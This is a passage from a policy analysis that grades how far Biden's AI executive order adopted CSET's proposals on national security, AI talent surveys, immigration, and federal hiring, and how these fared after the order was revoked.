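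The order also covered the risk that concerned Alstott. Homeland Security had to assess whether AI models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and recommend possible rules for those models. The Defense Department had to commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity, including the security of government data on pathogens and genes. Section 4.7 ordered agencies to review the risks of releasing federal data. Murdick had briefly called for better management of genomic data at the hearing, so that proposal also counts as "partly ordered".

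### The national security memorandum and technology monitoring

The order left most military and intelligence uses of AI to a separate document. Section 4.8 gave White House officials 270 days to draft a national security memorandum for the president. The memorandum had to guide the Defense Department and intelligence agencies in adopting AI, set out how they should manage risks to people's rights and safety, and require action against adversaries' threatening uses of AI.

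CSET's testimony and posts had not asked for the memorandum that section 4.8 required. The nearest proposal was Murdick's call for agencies to share information and adapt their policies together, with expertise in permanent government functions rather than only among political appointees. That proposal counts as "partly ordered" because section 4.8 required a coordinated plan but no permanent body to keep it up to date.

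Biden signed the memorandum on October 24, 2024, about three months after the deadline. As a separate document, it did not automatically lapse when Trump revoked the order. Whether it is still in force is unconfirmed.

Murdick had also proposed a well-funded office that would use public information to track new technologies in the United States and abroad. It would follow what rivals were funding, where skilled people were going to work and which supply chains had weak points. He wanted it partly as a safeguard against his priorities being wrong, since a threat that seemed minor one month could become urgent the next. The order's security provisions do not create such an office, so the proposal is rated "absent". In March 2025, CSET asked for something narrower, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence to monitor legal and illegal transfers of technology to China. It also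 asked for more intelligence from public sources on Chinese AI.

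## AI talent and immigration: what CSET proposed and what the order required

Biden's order included CSET's proposal on federal hiring almost as CSET had written it. On immigration, Biden told agencies to make existing visas easier to get. CSET blamed the limits on green cards (permanent residence) for driving some foreign graduates away, but only Congress could raise those limits. CSET also argued that a shortage of skilled people holds back AI research more than a shortage of computing power does. Its evidence supports that claim for most researchers, but not for those who build the largest models.

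### The case for people over computing power

By early 2023, two major US policies on AI were about computing power. The chip controls limited China's access to it, and a federal task force had proposed a $2.25 billion National AI Research Resource, largely to give American researchers more of it. In mid-2022, CSET had asked researchers whether computing power was what they lacked. *The Main Resource Is the Human* (2023), by Micah Musser and colleagues at CSET, reported the results, and *Resource Democratization* (2024), by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, described the method in detail.

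CSET drew up a list of 27,172 authors at US institutions who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, and added 3,894 people in industry, whom it found mainly through LinkedIn. It received 410 complete replies and 123 partial ones. Two-thirds of those who finished worked in universities. The main results were:

- 90 percent rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" very or extremely important to their most significant recent project. For "large amounts of compute" the figure was 52 percent.
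- If their budget doubled, 52 percent would first hire researchers or engineers. About a fifth would first buy computing power.
- They rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of computing power.

The first comparison favours talent, because almost every project needs skill but many do not need much computing power. The budget question is a better test because people had to choose.

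Other survey answers fit CSET's case less well. Fifty-nine percent of respondents strongly agreed that more computing power had driven AI progress over the past decade, while only 32 percent strongly agreed that more researchers had. For the next decade, the gap narrowed to 40 percent against 35 percent. Researchers who already used the most computing power were the most worried about getting enough.

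CSET advised the government to combine spending on computing with policies to develop talent. It warned that hardware alone might mostly help people who already used a lot of computing power.

The survey counts every researcher equally, so it provides little evidence about the few teams that train the largest models. Musser made a related point in The Hill's *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT* (2023). Charts of soaring computing needs came mostly from a database of "notable" models. About 75 percent of its 25 latest entries with computing data were language models, although language modelling makes up a much smaller share of AI research. The survey also predated ChatGPT, and if CSET invited everyone on its list, only about 1.3 percent completed it.

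### Why AI PhDs leave

Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020), in *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, surveyed people with recent AI doctorates from top-ranked US universities. They wrote to 2,325 graduates between November 2019 and January 2020, and 254 replied, of whom 211 worked in the United States and 43 abroad.

A third of the 43 said the US immigration system was "extremely relevant" to their decision to leave, compared with 60 percent for jobs abroad and 57 percent for family. When they gave their reasons in their own words, 23 percent mentioned immigration.

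A third of 43 is about 14 people. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. The survey's other figures imply that about a dozen of the 43 were US citizens, who would not have needed visas themselves, so immigration may have mattered to a larger share of the foreigners who left. The sample also probably missed many people who went to China. Of the graduates whose email addresses CSET could not find, 17 percent worked there, compared with 1 percent of those whose addresses it found.

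Among foreigners who had stayed in the United States, 60 percent reported significant difficulties with the immigration system, and most of those said the difficulties made them more likely to leave. Yet CSET's *Despite recent obstacles, majority of international AI PhDs want to work in the United States* found that about nine in ten foreign graduates stay at first and over four-fifths stay for five years or longer.

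Surveys like these cannot show how many more people would stay if the rules changed. Someone who blames the visa system might have left anyway for a job or a partner, and Aiken and colleagues expected some graduates to leave even with reform. The survey also did not cover people who had studied elsewhere and never tried to come.

### What CSET proposed

CSET told OSTP in March 2022 that roughly half of the AI experts in American universities and companies were born abroad. Its proposals for keeping and attracting such people were:

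- A coordinated effort to find and remove obstacles to residency for foreign AI experts. This was in the March 2022 filing.
- Relief from green-card limits, which put people from China and India on waiting lists lasting decades. The filing cited a House bill that would have lifted the limits for foreign-born PhDs in science and technology. Musser later called for higher caps on skilled immigration.
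- More subjects on the Department of Homeland Security's list of science and technology degrees. Foreign graduates in listed subjects can work in the country for up to three years after their studies, instead of one. CSET proposed this to the National Science Foundation in July 2023.

For training and hiring at home, CSET proposed:

- An official definition of the AI research workforce, with published data on who is in it.
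- More and better-trained school teachers in science and computing, and more investment in community colleges.
- A common framework matching AI skills to jobs, like the one that already existed for cybersecurity.
- New career routes modelled on CyberCorps, a scholarship programme that students repay with government service. They could also repay it by working for state, local or tribal governments.
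- Federal hiring by skill, with community college degrees and technical certificates accepted in place of a bachelor's degree. This was the last of the eight recommendations in the autumn 2023 post.

CSET (2023) said in its July comment that domestic training programmes were essential but slow, so the United States would also need highly skilled foreigners to meet immediate demand.

### What agencies could change without Congress

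Section 5.1 of the order aimed to attract AI talent from abroad. The text in the Federal Register includes some firm requirements. The State Department and Homeland Security had 90 days to streamline visa processing for people coming to work on, study or research AI. Homeland Security had 180 days to review the immigration routes open to experts and startup founders, and to begin any policy changes its Secretary thought necessary. It also had to publish a guide for AI experts and a report on how they had used the immigration system.

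Other instructions required officials only to "consider" changes, such as letting skilled workers renew visas without leaving the country and making it easier for them to become permanent residents. An agency could comply by considering a change and rejecting it. Fragomen, an immigration law firm, expected the effect to depend on agencies' resources and initiative. Another firm, BAL, pointed out in the National Law Review that work on visa renewal and on new rules for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, had begun before the order.

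A typical employment-based green card shows what agencies could and could not change:

1. The employer gets a labour certification, which establishes that no suitable American worker is available.
2. The employer petitions Homeland Security on the worker's behalf.
3. The worker waits for a place within the limits set by Congress. These allow about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for family members, and normally no more than 7 percent for people from any one country.
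4. The worker applies for permanent residence.

The Labor Department can shorten the first step by adding an occupation to Schedule A, its list of jobs with too few American workers. Section 5.1 required the department to ask the public which AI and other technical jobs had such shortages. But an Indian engineer in a listed job would still have to wait at the third step, and that wait can last 10 to 20 years, according to Law360's *How AI Executive Order Aims To Compete For Foreign Talent*.

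Agencies can speed up processing, renew visas within the United States and update their own lists of occupations and degrees. Only Congress can raise the annual visa limits, change each country's share or create a new type of visa.

### Federal hiring and the grades

Section 10.2 of the order dealt with AI staff in the government. It created a task force to speed up hiring and gave the Office of Personnel Management 180 days to issue guidance on skills-based hiring for AI, data and technology jobs. The guidance was meant to open those jobs to people with nontraditional academic backgrounds, as CSET wanted. This proposal was easy to adopt, though, because CSET had asked only that Congress encourage work the office was already doing.

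The order did less about training outside government. Section 5.2 required the Department of Energy to set up a pilot programme aimed at training 500 new researchers by 2025, and another section directed the National Science Foundation to prioritise AI education in its existing programmes. Section 5.2 also required a pilot of the National AI Research Resource within 90 days, to provide data and training as well as computing power.

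| CSET's proposal | Who could act | What the order did | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find obstacles in the immigration process | Agencies | Required reviews, a public report and a request for comment | Ordered |
| Remove those obstacles | Agencies, in part | Required faster visa processing, but left many other changes to officials' discretion | Partly ordered |
| Ease green-card limits | Congress | Nothing | Absent |
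| Add subjects to the degree list | Homeland Security | Nothing | Absent |
| Define and count the AI workforce | Agencies | Required data on immigration applications only | Partly ordered |
| Support teachers and community colleges | Agencies, with money from Congress | Gave general priority to AI education | Partly ordered |
| Create an AI skills framework | Agencies | Nothing for the wider workforce | Absent |
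| Expand career routes like CyberCorps | Congress and agencies | Nothing | Absent |
| Hire federal staff by skill | Personnel office | Required guidance within 180 days | Ordered |

In its December 5 comment to the budget office, CSET (2023) praised section 10.2 of the order but warned that without the staff to carry out the order, "federal efforts to regulate and deploy AI systems may falter". Agencies would need contracting officers and product managers as well as engineers. CSET also thought the new chief AI officers had too much to do, and advised large agencies not to give the job to someone who already had another major role. It wanted agencies to publish the skills of the people running each AI system and the number of contractors involved, which would have let outsiders check whether the staffing was adequate.

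### The advisory committee

CSET's immigration ideas also reached the White House through the National AI Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts who advise the president. The committee released its first annual report on May 2, 2023, six months before the order. According to CSET (2023), the report "heavily cited CSET research" and highlighted CSET's immigration recommendations. Catherine Aiken, who led the PhD survey, also testified before the committee.

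Those citations are stronger evidence of a link than similar wording, but the account comes from CSET itself and does not show that the people who drafted section 5.1 used the committee's report. Some of the changes listed in that section were already in progress.

### Visas and hiring since the order

Some of the immigration work produced results before Trump revoked the order. In December 2024, the State Department removed China, India and other countries from the list used to decide which exchange visitors must go home for two years. The new H-1B rules took effect on January 17, 2025, three days before the revocation.

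Other measures had stalled by then. A pilot programme for renewing visas inside the United States ended in April 2024. In March 2025, Schedule A still listed only nurses and physical therapists, according to *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (Oschinski, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2025).

Four people, two of whom worked at CSET, signed that filing, which went to the Trump administration as advice for the AI Action Plan. They proposed adding AI jobs to Schedule A, reviving visa renewal within the United States and letting the spouses of people with "extraordinary ability" visas work. They also proposed that the Defense Department recruit leading AI researchers from abroad, possibly including people at Chinese laboratories. The department had 100 special visas for researchers on its joint projects but was using only about 30 percent of them.

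In its filing, CSET accepted that the president could not increase the number of green cards, but said the administration could "recapture" more than 300,000 that earlier governments had left unused. That power is less certain than CSET implied, since Congress passed laws to authorise recaptures in 2000 and 2005.

CSET also sent the administration advice as an institution. The key recommendations it published from that advice included much more money for technical apprenticeships and community colleges, and scholarships to bring AI specialists into public service, but did not mention immigration.

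Immigration policy then moved further from what CSET had wanted. In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 payment, initially for one year, on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, Simon (2026) argued that recent restrictions meant to weaken China could do more damage to the American system for developing talent.

Federal policy continued to favor skills-based hiring under Trump. He froze most federal civilian hiring on his first day in office, but in May 2025 the Office of Personnel Management again told agencies, in its Merit Hiring Plan, to assess skills and drop unnecessary degree requirements. In December 2025, the office announced a Tech Force of about 1,000 technologists, who would work in agencies for up to two years.

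Researchers already established in the United States have mostly stayed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, and found that 87 were still there in late 2025 and ten had left for Chinese companies or universities. But these researchers had arrived years earlier, so the figures do not show whether newer graduates are still choosing to come.
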